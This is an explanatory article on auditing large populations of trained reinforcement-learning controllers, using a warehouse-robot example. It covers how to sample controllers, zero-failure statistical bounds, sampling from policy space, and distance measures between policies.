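# Auditing a large population of learned controllers by comparing their behaviour

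## The problem: many controllers and few trials

A learned controller is a program that chooses the actions of a machine, such as a robot or a vehicle. Engineers train it instead of writing its rules by hand. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a neural network tries actions in a simulator and receives a numerical reward after each, and an algorithm adjusts the network to increase the rewards. Training starts from random parameters and runs into random situations, so two runs of the same code produce different controllers. Engineers also vary the settings. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) give both the randomness and the varied settings as reasons why it is common to train more than one controller for a task, and they trained over 100 for each of four small video games. A company with cheap computing can end up with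 thousands. Somebody then has to judge how safe the whole set is, usually with far fewer trials than it would take to test every controller thoroughly. One response is auditing by comparison, in which the auditor tests a sample of controllers, looks at where their behaviour differs, and uses the results to draw conclusions about the rest.

### States, actions, policies and episodes

A robot has to cross a warehouse floor, five cells wide and four cells deep, from the south-west corner to the north-east corner. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. As long as nothing else on the floor moves, the robot's cell is a full description, so there are 20 states, one for each cell. An action is one of the robot's choices, here a step north, south, east or west. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state; a deterministic policy always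 gives the same action in the same state. A controller is one trained system that carries out a policy.

The usual mathematical model for this setting is the Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state (Grand-Clément, 2026, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*). A controller with memory also fits this model if its memory is treated as part of the state.

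An episode is one run of a controller from a start state to an end. The policy "east until the wall, then north" produces an episode through eight cells. Its visitation distribution, which records how often a policy enters each state, is 1/8 on each of those cells and zero on the other twelve. Suppose another policy chooses in the start cell, with equal probability, between that route and going north first, then east. The start and end cells still get 1/8 each, the twelve other cells along the edge get 1/16 each, and the six cells in the middle get zero. *Multiple-policy Evaluation via Density Estimation* (Chen, Pacchiano and Paschalidis, 2024) defines the distribution separately for each step of the episode; averaging over the eight steps gives the figures here.

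The zeros matter for safety because, as Grand-Clément points out, a policy can be optimal for a given start without acting well in states it never visits from there. If a pallet in the southern aisle forces the robot off its route, the controller has to choose actions in cells where its reward may never have depended on the choice.

### Counting the policies

*On the Complexity of Policy Iteration* (2013) gives the number of deterministic policies for n states and k actions as k^n. With the floor empty, each of the 20 cells is one state with four possible actions, so there are 4^20 policies, or about 1.1 trillion. A simulator that runs 1,000 episodes a second would need about 35 years to run one episode of each policy. If the state also records which of the 20 cells one person is standing in, there are 400 states and 4^400 policies, a number with 241 digits.

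The raw count exaggerates the variety of behaviour. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) notes that deterministic policies that differ only in unreachable states have identical state-action frequencies. Observation therefore cannot tell such policies apart. On the empty floor, the east-then-north episode depends on the choices in only seven cells, because it ends on arrival in the eighth. The choices in the other 13 cells are free, so 4^13 policies, about 67 million, produce exactly that episode. Only 976 routes lead from corner to corner without repeating a cell. This reduction depends on one fixed start and a floor where nothing moves. If episodes may begin anywhere and people walk about, far more states become reachable, and the choices in them also affect behaviour.

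The problem is even worse for trained networks. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) studies a small wheeled robot whose network takes nine numbers (seven laser distance readings, plus the angle and distance to the target) and picks one of three moves. Dividing each input into only ten levels gives a billion states, and the number of possible policies then has about 477 million digits. The population of trained controllers is tiny by comparison, and an auditor can list all of it.

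### Two senses of "safe"

An unsafe event is an outcome the audit is meant to rule out, and the auditor has to define it before testing. On the warehouse floor, it might be the robot entering a cell where a person stands. Once the event is defined, a policy can be safe in two different senses.

The first sense is a low failure rate, meaning a low probability that an episode under stated operating conditions contains an unsafe event. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) score an episode 1 if it violates the safety property and 0 if it does not, then average the scores over the disturbances that the environment may produce, weighted by their likelihood. A claim of this kind needs a threshold and specific conditions (how many people, walking how fast, on which floor plan), because the same policy has a different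 failure rate on a busier floor.

Safety in the second sense means that no unsafe event, such as a collision, can be reached from any permitted start under any permitted sequence of disturbances, however improbable.

A single collision disproves the claim that no collision is reachable, but the controller may still have a low failure rate. Collision-free episodes are evidence of a low failure rate, but they cannot prove that no collision is reachable unless they cover every possibility. Corso and colleagues warn that a tester who sees only inputs and outputs may need a prohibitive or even infinite number of samples to do that. The alternative is formal verification, which uses software to reason about all inputs of interest at once, but it is computationally hard and scales badly to large networks.

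In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 controllers on each of two navigation tasks, varying only the random seed, and selected the five best for each task. None of the selected controllers collided in 100 random trials, but a verifier found inputs on which each one acts unsafely. A longer comparison in the same paper, on one of the tasks, reports collision rates of 0.21% to 0.62% for its five controllers. If these are percentages of episodes, each controller's chance of completing 100 trials without a collision was between 54% and 81%, depending on its collision rate, so the clean record is not surprising.

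The verifier also searches over inputs, so it can find one on which the network fails but which the robot could never encounter. Showing that the failure can occur requires finding a way for the robot to reach that situation. Amir and colleagues did part of this and confirmed violations on a physical robot.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A buyer of a trained controller wants to know whether that controller is safe. Someone choosing between training methods, or judging a supplier, cares more about what share of the population is unsafe. The question of whether the policy space contains an unsafe policy covers every policy that anyone could write down or train for the task.

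The wheeled robot is a rare case in which a verifier examined every controller in the population, so the results have no sampling error. Amir and colleagues produced 780 controllers using three training algorithms, 52 random seeds per algorithm and five stages of training per seed. All had reached at least 96% success in training. Yet 752 violated at least one of three collision properties, meaning that some input exists on which the controller drives into an obstacle although another direction is free. These included all 260 controllers trained with DDQN, 256 trained with Reinforce and 236 trained with PPO. Including three further properties about turning on the spot for ever raised the total to 778.

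So the population is overwhelmingly unsafe in the second sense, but 28 of its controllers passed the collision checks. Someone who needs one controller for one robot could start from those 28. The counts also don't show how often a controller fails. A controller that fails on a single input it would meet once in a decade counts the same as one that hits a wall every day.

Taken literally, the question about the policy space is hardly worth asking, because the answer is nearly always yes. The 1.1 trillion policies for the grid, for example, include some that lead straight to wherever a person is standing. The question becomes useful when it is narrowed to the policies that a given training method might produce on its next run, and answering it then requires sampling what the method produces. Betten and colleagues also treat the set of all possible policies as the system under test, but they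 do so to collect situations in which many policies fail.

Testing 60 controllers without a failure gives an auditor some information about the population, but at best indirect evidence about any particular controller outside the 60. It cannot show that the policy space is free of unsafe policies.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a controller has failure rate p and the auditor runs n independent episodes. Each is clean with probability 1 − p, so all of them are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. To work at 95% confidence, the auditor discards every value of p under which a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The largest value left standing solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

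p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the zero-failure bound, the highest failure rate compatible at that confidence with seeing no failures in n trials. Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, the bound is about 3/n.

| Clean episodes (n) | Zero-failure bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

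The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A controller with 50 clean episodes may well be flawless, but 50 episodes are too few to distinguish it from one that fails one time in twenty. The same arithmetic applies to sampling controllers. If an auditor drew 59 controllers at random from a large population and could establish for certain that all 59 were safe, the auditor could conclude with the same confidence that less than 5% of the population is unsafe.

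Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, observe that robotics researchers commonly judge a policy on fewer than 50 runs, which puts much published work in the upper rows of the table. They also explain that such bounds assume the episodes are independent and come from the same distribution, and that the tester should fix the number of runs and the rule for choosing starts beforehand. The calculation is invalid if the tester keeps going until the record looks good, or if conditions change partway through, as when the sun sets and the light changes. Where independence is in doubt, Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, derive conservative bounds for the no-failure case that account for that doubt. In a simulator, a deterministic controller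 replayed from the same start with the same random numbers produces the same episode, so fifty replays count as one trial.

A bound holds only for the conditions that the episodes came from. Vincent and colleagues tested a robot trained to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. It succeeded in 38 of 50 runs in one new setting, but in only 4 of 50 in another, where a second red object was in view.

### An invented warehouse

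The following example and its numbers are invented. A company has trained 2,000 controllers for a warehouse robot, using 10 training recipes (a recipe is a combination of algorithm, reward and settings) with 200 random seeds each. The unsafe event is a collision with a person. The oracle, which determines whether an observed behaviour is unsafe, is a contact check in the simulator. The simulator draws the robot's start and the people's movements from a fixed distribution, and the auditor can run at most 100,000 episodes in total.

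The auditor samples both controllers and states, since each episode visits only some of the situations that could arise. Either sample can miss the fault. Suppose that 20 of the 2,000 controllers collide in 1% of their episodes and the rest never do. If the auditor runs every controller for 50 episodes, each faulty one has a 60% chance of never colliding, and about 12 of the 20 pass. If the auditor instead draws 100 controllers at random and runs each for 1,000 episodes, any faulty one among them will almost certainly collide. But the draw has a 36% chance of containing none of the 20, and on average it leaves 19 of them untested.

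If the auditor runs 50 episodes on each of the 2,000 controllers and sees no collisions, they can bound each controller's failure rate at about 5.8% with 95% confidence. That is one collision in every 17 episodes, which no warehouse would accept. The bound also applies to only one controller at a time. If all 2,000 had a failure rate of 5.8%, about 100 of them would still show a clean record. A bound that covers every controller at once with the same confidence is 19%. Lowering each individual bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 episodes per controller, or six million in all, which is sixty times the budget. As Chen and colleagues note, the number of trials needed to test controllers one at a time grows in proportion to the number of controllers, though sharing trials between similar controllers can reduce the total.

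Pooling the results gives a much tighter bound, but only on the average. Across 100,000 clean episodes, the population's average failure rate is at most about 0.003%. This applies to the simulated conditions, not to states that no controller has entered. That average could still include one controller that hits a person in about one in 17 episodes, if the other 1,999 never hit anyone.

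## Choosing which controllers to test

An auditor who has 2,000 controllers and can run 100,000 episodes in total has to decide which controllers to run and how many times to run each one. That choice limits what the auditor can conclude from the results.

### The sampling frame

The auditor draws controllers from a list called the sampling frame, which has 2,000 entries for the warehouse population. Each entry should record the training recipe, the random seed, the hyperparameters (settings that engineers fix before training, such as network size) and the checkpoint. A checkpoint is a copy of the network that the training program saves partway through a run. One run can produce dozens of checkpoints, and the auditor needs to know which ones the company might install.

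An audit's conclusions apply only to the controllers on its list. Amir and colleagues verified only wheeled-robot controllers that had done well in training, so their counts describe successful controllers, not everything the three algorithms produce. A list can also be too broad. If the warehouse company plans to install only its ten highest-scoring controllers, the share of unsafe controllers among all 2,000 may not apply to those ten, because high scorers may be faster and less careful than the rest.

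Including several checkpoints from each training run makes a sample look larger than it is. The 260 wheeled-robot controllers per algorithm, for example, came from 52 runs. Suppose another auditor tested a similar set and found all 260 controllers safe. If the checkpoints from a run are always safe or unsafe together, the sample is really 52 runs, and the 95% upper bound on the unsafe share is 5.6% instead of 1.1%. For weaker dependence, the usual correction divides the number of controllers by 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of checkpoints per run and ρ is the correlation between them. With five checkpoints per run and a correlation of 0.5, the 260 controllers count as about 87 independent ones. Listing one checkpoint per run avoids the problem.

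The seeds are arbitrary, so the results from 200 runs of one recipe are good evidence about the 201st run. But the engineers picked the ten recipes deliberately, so no calculation can extend the results to an eleventh recipe.

### Random and stratified samples

In a simple random sample, every controller on the list is equally likely to be chosen. Suppose 60 of the 2,000 controllers are unsafe and testing always exposes an unsafe controller. Testing a random sample of 60 then has a 16% chance of finding none of the unsafe ones.

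Stratified sampling divides the list into groups and draws from each. Taking six controllers from each of the ten recipes guarantees that every recipe is tested. If all 60 unsafe controllers came from one recipe, the chance of missing them falls to 11%. If they are spread evenly over the recipes, stratifying makes no difference to the chance of missing them. The probability that a stratified sample contains no unsafe controllers is the product of (1 − u)^6 over the recipes, where u is each recipe's unsafe share. For a given overall share, that product is largest when all recipes have the same unsafe share, and then it equals the figure for a simple random sample. The zero-failure bound on the whole population therefore still holds. But the bound on any single recipe is weak, because six safe controllers only show that less than 39% of that recipe's controllers are unsafe.

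Training recipes can differ a lot in how many safe controllers they produce. Of the 28 wheeled-robot controllers that passed the collision checks, 24 came from PPO, four from Reinforce and none from DDQN. An auditor who suspects one recipe can sample more of its controllers, provided the estimate corrects for the oversampling. If an auditor takes 33 controllers from the suspect recipe and three from each of the other nine, and finds ten unsafe controllers, all from the suspect recipe, the raw share is 10 out of 60, or 17%. But if the suspect recipe makes up a tenth of the population, the correct estimate is a tenth of 10/33, or about 3%.

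### Deliberately diverse samples

An auditor can also pick controllers that behave unusually. Fraschini, Tenedini and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Behavioral Compression*, did this with 50,000 small, untrained neural networks with random weights. They scored each network by the states it visited and kept the top 5%. The score is the entropy of the network's visitation distribution plus the divergence of that distribution from the average for the whole population. The entropy is higher when the network spreads its time more evenly over states.

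In the warehouse example, 99 of the 100 controllers go east and then north, and one goes north and then east. Each controller spends equal time in eight cells, so each has an entropy of ln 8, or 2.08. The two routes share only the start and end cells. In its other six cells, the odd controller is present 100 times as often as the population average, so its divergence is 6/8 × ln 100, or 3.45. The divergence of each of the others is 0.008. Adding entropy and divergence gives the odd controller a score of 5.53 and the others 2.09, so the odd controller ranks first. A random sample of five controllers would include it only 5% of the time.

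An earlier method scored policies by how much their immediate actions differed from those of similar policies. On a simulated two-jointed arm, Fraschini and colleagues found that this method often discarded the rare policies that earned high rewards, while selecting policies by the states they visited kept them. Selecting by visited states would plausibly also keep rare dangerous behaviour, but the researchers were looking for useful behaviour and did not test this.

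A diverse sample does not give an unbiased estimate of the share of controllers that are unsafe. If the odd controller is the only one of the 100 that hits people, an auditor who tests the five highest scorers finds that one in five is unsafe. The sample can also underestimate the share, because a controller that takes the common route but brakes too late visits almost the same cells as its neighbours, gets a low score and is never tested. Weighting corrected the bias for the suspect recipe, but it cannot do so here because most controllers had no chance of being selected. One solution is to select controllers at random, with probabilities that rise with the score but are always above zero, and to weight each result by the inverse of that controller's selection probability. A simpler solution is to estimate the share from a separate random sample and report the diverse sample only as a search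 for faults.

Scoring also requires episodes, because the auditor has to run every controller to see where it goes. Running 2,000 controllers for ten episodes each would use a fifth of the warehouse budget. The auditor can also select only from behaviours already in the population. Fraschini, in *Advancing Behavioral Compression in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledges that the range of behaviour in the initial set of policies limits what the method can achieve.

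### More controllers or more episodes

Real testing doesn't always expose an unsafe controller. Call a controller unsafe if it fails at least once in 1,000 episodes on average. One that only just meets this definition gets through n episodes without a failure with probability 0.999^n. If a share u of the population is unsafe, a randomly drawn controller has a clean record with probability at most 1 − u(1 − 0.999^n), and m of them all have clean records with probability at most

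[1 − u(1 − 0.999^n)]^m.

Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for u gives the highest unsafe share compatible, at 95% confidence, with having seen no failure:

u = (1 − 0.05^(1/m)) / (1 − 0.999^n).

For 60 controllers with 1,667 episodes each, the numerator is 0.0487. An unsafe controller has a 19% chance of passing, so the denominator is 0.811 and the bound is 6.0%. The table compares four ways of dividing roughly 100,000 episodes. Its last column gives the zero-failure bound on the failure rate of a single tested controller.

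| Controllers tested | Episodes each | Chance that an unsafe controller passes | Bound on the unsafe share | Bound on one tested controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 3,030 | 4.8% | 9.1% | 0.10% |
| 60 | 1,667 | 18.9% | 6.0% | 0.18% |
| 300 | 333 | 71.7% | 3.5% | 0.90% |
| 2,000 | 50 | 95.1% | 3.0% | 5.8% |

An auditor who tests the whole population can bound the number of unsafe controllers directly, without the formula. Sixty unsafe controllers would all pass with probability 0.951^60, which is just under 5%, so if all 2,000 controllers pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most 59 are unsafe.

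Testing more controllers lowers the bound on the share, but only to about 3% unless the auditor also increases the total number of episodes. If 3% of the controllers fail once in 1,000 episodes and the rest never fail, the population's average failure rate is 0.003%, so 100,000 episodes will contain three failures on average, however the auditor distributes them.

The advantage of testing many controllers depends on how often the unsafe ones fail. If "unsafe" meant failing once in 100 episodes, the bound would be 4.9% for 60 controllers, 1.0% for 300 and 0.25% for all 2,000. If it meant failing once in 10,000, the bound would be about 30% or more for every design.

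Running all 2,000 controllers for 50 episodes each gives the tightest bound on the share that are unsafe, but it identifies few of the unsafe ones. If 60 controllers are unsafe, the auditor can expect about three of them to collide. The other 57 finish without a collision, so the results can't distinguish them from the 1,940 safe ones. With 60 controllers and 1,667 episodes each, the sample contains about two unsafe controllers on average, and each has an 81% chance of colliding at least once. The auditor learns little about the 1,940 untested controllers, but the company could reasonably choose one from the tested group. Testing a few controllers thoroughly therefore suits someone who needs a single controller, while testing many suits someone judging a supplier's whole output. Of the four designs, only the one with 33 controllers gives each enough episodes to bring its own bound down to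 the threshold of once in 1,000, and that bound needs a correction if it has to hold for all 33 at once.

### Drawing policies by number

None of this shows how badly some other policy could behave on the same floor. An auditor can explore that with lightweight scheduler sampling, which samples from the policy space itself. The technique comes from statistical model checking, a field that uses simulation to estimate how likely a formal model is to satisfy a stated property. In that field, a policy is called a scheduler or strategy.

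A policy written as a table needs one entry per state, which is impossible for a system with trillions of states. Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez (2013), in *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, replaced the table with a single whole number. A hash function, which is fixed arithmetic that scrambles its input, combines this number with the states visited so far, and the result determines the next action. If the function combines the number with only the current state, the policy has no memory. In a state with k available actions, the remainder after dividing the hash by k determines which action is taken (Budde, D'Argenio and Hartmanns, 2024, *Digging for Decision Trees*).

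In a toy version for the warehouse floor, the simulator computes a hash by multiplying the policy's number by 32, adding the cell's number, squaring the result and taking the remainder after dividing by 97. Cell numbers start at 0 in the south-west corner and increase eastwards. The remainder after dividing the hash by 4 gives the direction: 0 is north, 1 is east, 2 is south and 3 is west. Policy 7 has a hash of 27 in cell 0, so it drives west into the wall and stays there. Policy 8 has hashes of 61 in cell 0 and 89 in cell 1, so it goes east twice, but its hash in cell 2 is 22 and it drives south into the wall. The simulator stores only the policy's number and can recompute the same choice whenever the robot returns to a cell.

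The simulation's random events and the policy's choices need separate random number generators, a setup described in *Lightweight Monte Carlo Verification of Markov Decision Processes with Rewards* (2014). The auditor gives the generator for random events a new seed for every run and keeps the policy's generator tied to the policy's number. The environment then varies while the policy stays the same, so repeated runs estimate that policy's failure rate.

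The numbering does not cover every policy. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling (extended version)* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) uses 32-bit numbers, which can identify about 4.3 billion policies, or at most one in 256 of those for the empty floor. Longer numbers would cover more policies, but time is the tighter limit. Each experiment in the paper sampled fewer than 10,000 policies.

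### Spending the budget in rounds

Giving every sampled policy the same number of runs wastes most of them on policies that are clearly not the worst. D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues (2014), in *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, start from the same trade-off between policies and runs as in the table above. Their method looks for the policy that makes some event most likely, so if the event is a collision, it looks for the most dangerous policy. For M policies with N runs each, they consider the product

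(1 − (1 − g)^M) × (1 − (1 − p)^N),

where g is the share of policies that are close to the worst and p is the average probability of the event under those policies. The first factor is the chance of drawing at least one near-worst policy, and the second is the chance that such a policy shows the event at least once. Suppose g is 1 in 1,000, p is 20%, and the budget is 100,000 runs. The product is 10% for 100 policies with 1,000 runs each and 98% for 5,000 policies with 20 runs each. It drops back to 20% for 100,000 policies with one run each, although the formula is pessimistic there because it credits only one near-worst policy and the sample would contain about 100.

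Nobody knows g or p beforehand, so the method begins with a rough survey. With a budget of 100,000 runs per round, it draws 317 policies and runs each 317 times. If the worst of these fails in 20% of its runs, five runs should be enough to see a similar policy fail once. The second round therefore draws 20,000 new policies, runs each five times, and keeps those that failed at least once. Each later round ranks the remaining policies, drops the half that failed less often, and divides another 100,000 runs among the rest. The number of runs per policy doubles each time, until the estimates are precise enough.

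This works best when the worst policies fail often. A policy that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 73% chance of showing no failures in the opening survey.

The 2014 paper applies the method to a wireless network protocol, estimating the highest and lowest probability that messages collide a second time within a given number of steps. Each estimate took 1.2 million runs. For the same precision, simple sampling had used about 270 million runs (4,000 policies with 67,937 runs each). Another model, in which six tourists try to meet, has about 5 × 10^16 states, far too many for exact methods. The worst case there is the lowest probability of meeting, which smaller versions of the model imply is 0.5 within 20 steps and 0.75 within 25. Sampling gave 0.496 and 0.745 after a few tens of seconds on 64 processor cores.

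### Why the worst policy found is only a one-sided bound

The worst policy that exists is at least as bad as the worst one in the sample, apart from statistical error, which can produce an estimate of 0.496 when the true minimum is 0.5. The sample doesn't show how much worse the true worst case could be. The estimate's confidence level doesn't cover that gap either, because it applies only to the measurement of the sampled policies.

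D'Argenio and colleagues (2025) explain why more statistics cannot close this gap. Bounding the worst case from the other side would require knowing the probability that a randomly drawn policy is a worst one, and finding that probability amounts to solving the original problem.

Sampling does support a claim about what share of policies could be worse than those tested. If an auditor draws 3,000 policies uniformly and measures each one accurately, then with 95% confidence fewer than 0.1% of all policies are worse than the worst one drawn. On the empty warehouse floor, however, 0.1% is about 1.1 billion policies.

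The gap varies widely in the published results. In the 2014 experiments, the estimates for one algorithm, designed to recover from faulty states by itself, fell outside the error margins around the true values. In the 2025 paper, which deals with finding the best trade-offs between several objectives, the gap is the factor by which the sampled results would need scaling to match the best possible ones, so 1 is perfect. The factor was between 1.00 and 1.07 on a small treasure-hunting task, but between 43.5 and 117 on the largest version of a task called breakable bottles. An exact solver failed to finish that version within an hour, while sampling took less than half a minute. Someone with only the sampled results could not have told the good case from the bad one.

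### Random policies are poor stand-ins for trained ones

Randomly sampled policies need no training, but they can't replace trained controllers in an audit because a random policy for the empty floor almost never crosses it. A route of L steps fixes the choice in L cells, so a uniformly drawn policy follows that route with probability (1/4)^L. Of the 976 possible routes, 35 take seven steps and the other 941 take at least nine, so the chance of reaching the far corner is at most 35/4^7 + 941/4^9, or about 0.57%. All the other policies get stuck against a wall or go round in circles.

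A trained controller normally crosses the floor and meets people in aisles that most random policies never enter. The share of random policies that hit someone could be much higher or lower than the share of trained controllers that do, and one cannot be inferred from the other. A hashed policy also chooses unrelated actions in neighbouring cells, whereas neural networks tend to respond similarly to similar inputs. A fault in a trained controller may therefore extend over a whole region of states, which a hashed policy would rarely reproduce.

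Random network weights are a partial remedy, because they at least produce policies with the structure of a network. But Fraschini and colleagues found that high-reward behaviour was very rare among their 50,000 untrained networks, and even rarer on harder tasks such as controlling a one-legged hopping robot. They suggest generating the initial set with algorithms that train policies to explore.

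Budde and colleagues say that sampling works if a random policy is reasonably likely to be near the optimum, and that it usually fails if many decisions each have to be exactly right. Their own task is of the first kind. In a simulated open-pit mine, a policy sends trucks between shovels and dumps to move as much material as possible in a shift. Choosing every destination at random came fairly close to the best policies that sampling found. Sampling was better at finding bad policies than good ones, and the bad ones moved much less material than random choice did. Raising the sample from 1,000 policies to 10,000, with ten times as many runs, made the search far slower and improved the results only slightly. Limiting the policies' input to a few selected features, such as how many trucks were heading for each shovel, helped more with finding the bad ones.

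For the warehouse auditor, random policies are therefore useful mainly for finding dangerous situations. If a random policy hits a person, the auditor knows a collision is possible in the simulator, and can place the trained controllers in the state just before the collision to see what they do.

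## Measuring how differently two controllers behave

Two controllers may choose different actions in the same state, and the difference can be trivial or dangerous. An auditor comparing many controllers needs a numerical measure of how much any two differ. Researchers have proposed several such measures, and the same pair can be close under one and far apart under another.

### Levels at which policies can match

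*Towards A Unified Policy Abstraction Theory and Representation Learning Approach* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) orders the possible meanings of "the same policy" from strictest to loosest. The table shows five of the levels.

| Level | Two policies count as the same if | Differences left out |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | their networks contain identical numbers | none |
| Actions | they choose each action with the same probability in every state | how the network computes the action |
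| Next state | they lead to each next state with the same probability, from every state | different actions with the same effect |
| States visited | they enter each state equally often per episode | choices in states they never reach, and the order of visits |
| Value | they earn the same average reward | how they earn it |

Policies that match at one level in the table also match at every lower level, but they can differ at higher levels. For example, reordering the units in a network's hidden layer changes its parameters but not its actions, so comparing parameters is useful mainly for spotting exact copies.

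Two controllers that visit the same states equally often are guaranteed to have the same value only if the reward depends on the state alone. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2022) left out this condition in an earlier version of the paper, under the same title. A similar condition applies to safety. If the simulator records a collision as a state that ends the episode, the failure rate is the average number of visits to that state per episode, so two controllers with the same visits have the same failure rate. But if a site rule forbids emergency braking with a load, and the recorded state contains only the robot's cell, two controllers can visit the same cells equally often while only one breaks the rule.

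Zhang and colleagues counted how many policies remain distinct at each level on three small tasks. In Nchain, 19,683 policies reduce to 81 when policies with the same effect on the next state are counted as one, and to 63 when policies with the same value are. In Upworld, the same number of policies reduces to 8,748 by next state but to 161 by value, so an average of about 122 policies share each value.

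Policies with equal value can differ in ways that affect safety. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, trained two teams of simulated robots to carry an unevenly loaded bar through a gap. In one team both robots used the same policy, and in the other each had its own. Both teams earned the maximum reward, but when the researchers added noise to the sensor readings, the team with separate policies performed better.

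### Formulas for the distance

Trained networks almost never match exactly, so an auditor needs a measure of degree. For an action distance, the auditor picks a fixed set of reference states, asks both controllers for their actions in each one, and averages the differences:

d(A, B) = Σ w(s) × D(s).

Here w(s) is the weight of state s, and the weights add up to 1. D(s) is the difference between the two controllers' actions in that state. For deterministic controllers with a few possible actions, D(s) is 1 if the actions differ and 0 if they match, so d is the weighted share of reference states in which the controllers disagree. If the controllers choose actions probabilistically, D(s) is half the sum, over all actions, of the absolute difference between the two controllers' probabilities of choosing that action.

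Controllers for motors often output a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over a continuous command, described by a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each motor. Bettini and colleagues compare such distributions with the 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures the least effort needed to shift the probability of one distribution until it matches the other. When the motors' commands are independent, the distance has a simple closed form:

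W₂ = √[Σ (μ_A − μ_B)² + Σ (σ_A − σ_B)²],

where the sums run over the motors. If controller A commands a speed with mean 0.2 m/s and standard deviation 0.1, and controller B one with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, the distance is √(0.09 + 0.16), or 0.5 m/s. Commands in different units, such as speed and steering angle, need rescaling first, or the one with the larger numbers will dominate.

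A common alternative, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, can become very large when controllers are nearly deterministic. For means of 0.2 and 0.5 and equal standard deviations, W₂ is always 0.3. The KL divergence is 4.5 if the standard deviations are 0.1 and 450 if they are 0.01, although the robots' speeds differ by about as much in both cases. The KL divergence also doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule that the distance from A to B is at most the distance from A to C plus the distance from C to B. When a measure satisfies this rule, the distances from 2,000 controllers to one common controller give an upper limit on the distance between any two of them, which reduces the need to compute all 1,999,000 pairwise distances.

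A next-state distance uses the same weighted average, but D(s) compares where the two controllers end up one step later. It requires a simulator that can start in any reference state. A visitation distance compares the visitation distributions v_A and v_B:

d(A, B) = ½ Σ |v_A(s) − v_B(s)|.

A state-distribution distance compares how often two controllers visit each state. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for controllers that share no states. The auditor has to run episodes of both controllers to estimate it. An outcome distance is the difference between the two controllers' results, such as their average rewards or failure rates.

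Bettini and colleagues describe a whole team by averaging the action distance over all pairs. In a large population, that average can hide an unusual controller. If 1,999 controllers are identical and one differs from them by a distance x, the average is only x/1,000.

### Three pairs on the warehouse floor

The empty floor has 20 cells, and the robot has to choose an action in 19 of them, because the episode ends in the north-east corner. All six controllers below are deterministic. The usual route is east along the southern edge, then north.

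Controllers A and B both take the usual route. In the 12 cells off the route, A would go north and B would go west. They disagree in 12 of 19 cells, or 63%, but no episode from the normal start ever shows it. (They lead to different next states in only 11 cells, because in the north-west corner both push against a wall and stay put.)

Now suppose the floor has an open edge beside the south-east corner, where the robot should turn north. Controller C turns, while controller D continues east and falls off. They make the same choice in every other cell, so they disagree in one cell of 19, or 5%. C spends 1/8 of its time in each of eight cells. D spends 1/6 in each of five of those cells and 1/6 in the fallen state, which gives a visitation distance of 0.375.

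Controllers E and F also disagree in just one cell. E takes the usual route, while F turns north one cell early and rejoins the route one cell further on, and nothing bad happens to either.

| Pair | Action distance, 19 cells | Action distance, 7 cells on the usual route | Visitation distance | Difference in failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B: differ only off the route | 63% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
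| C and D: differ at the drop | 5% | 14% | 0.375 | 100% |
| E and F: harmless detour | 5% | 14% | 0.125 | 0% |

Measured over all 19 cells, the action distance between A and B is far larger than that between C and D. The visitation distance ranks the two pairs in the opposite order. Measuring the action distance over only the seven cells on the usual route corrects the order, but it still can't distinguish the fall from the detour.

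The visitation distance does well here only because D falls every time. Suppose D falls in only one episode out of 1,000 and turns north correctly in the rest. Its visitation distance from C is then about 0.0003, more than 400 times smaller than the distance between E and F. An auditor who ranked pairs by visitation distance would put the detour far above the fatal fault. If the auditor estimated the distance from 100 episodes of D, there is a 90% chance that D would never fall in them and the fault would go undetected.

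Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki (2020), in *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit*, found similar reversals on small grids, with 10,000 episodes per policy. In one, a single action decided whether the policy went through a doorway, and the action distance between the two policies was very small although one of them never reached the other side. In another, the policies differed only in cells they could not reach, but the action distance was high. They also made the environment more and more random, until both policies wandered aimlessly. The action distance stayed the same because it does not depend on an action's effect on the environment. Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on three grids and found that the next-state distance separated the two policies in every setting.

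Action distances can still be useful. In a grid task where some wrong moves reset the episode and others did nothing, Kanervisto and colleagues also used distances to limit how much each training update could change a policy. They judged an action measure best suited to this task. It used the largest difference in any state instead of the average, so agreement in other states could not dilute a big change in one.

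### Turning a controller into a vector

Robots have too many states for a table of cells, so several methods summarise each controller as a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. An auditor can then calculate the distances between these vectors.

Policy supervectors, which Kanervisto and colleagues adapted from speaker recognition, describe where a controller goes. The auditor runs every controller for some episodes and records the states. A program pools all the states and fits a Gaussian mixture model to them, which describes the data as a number of overlapping clouds (64 in the main experiments), each with a centre, a spread and a weight. For each controller, the program then moves every centre towards the controller's own states:

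new centre = α × (average of the controller's states in that cloud) + (1 − α) × (old centre).

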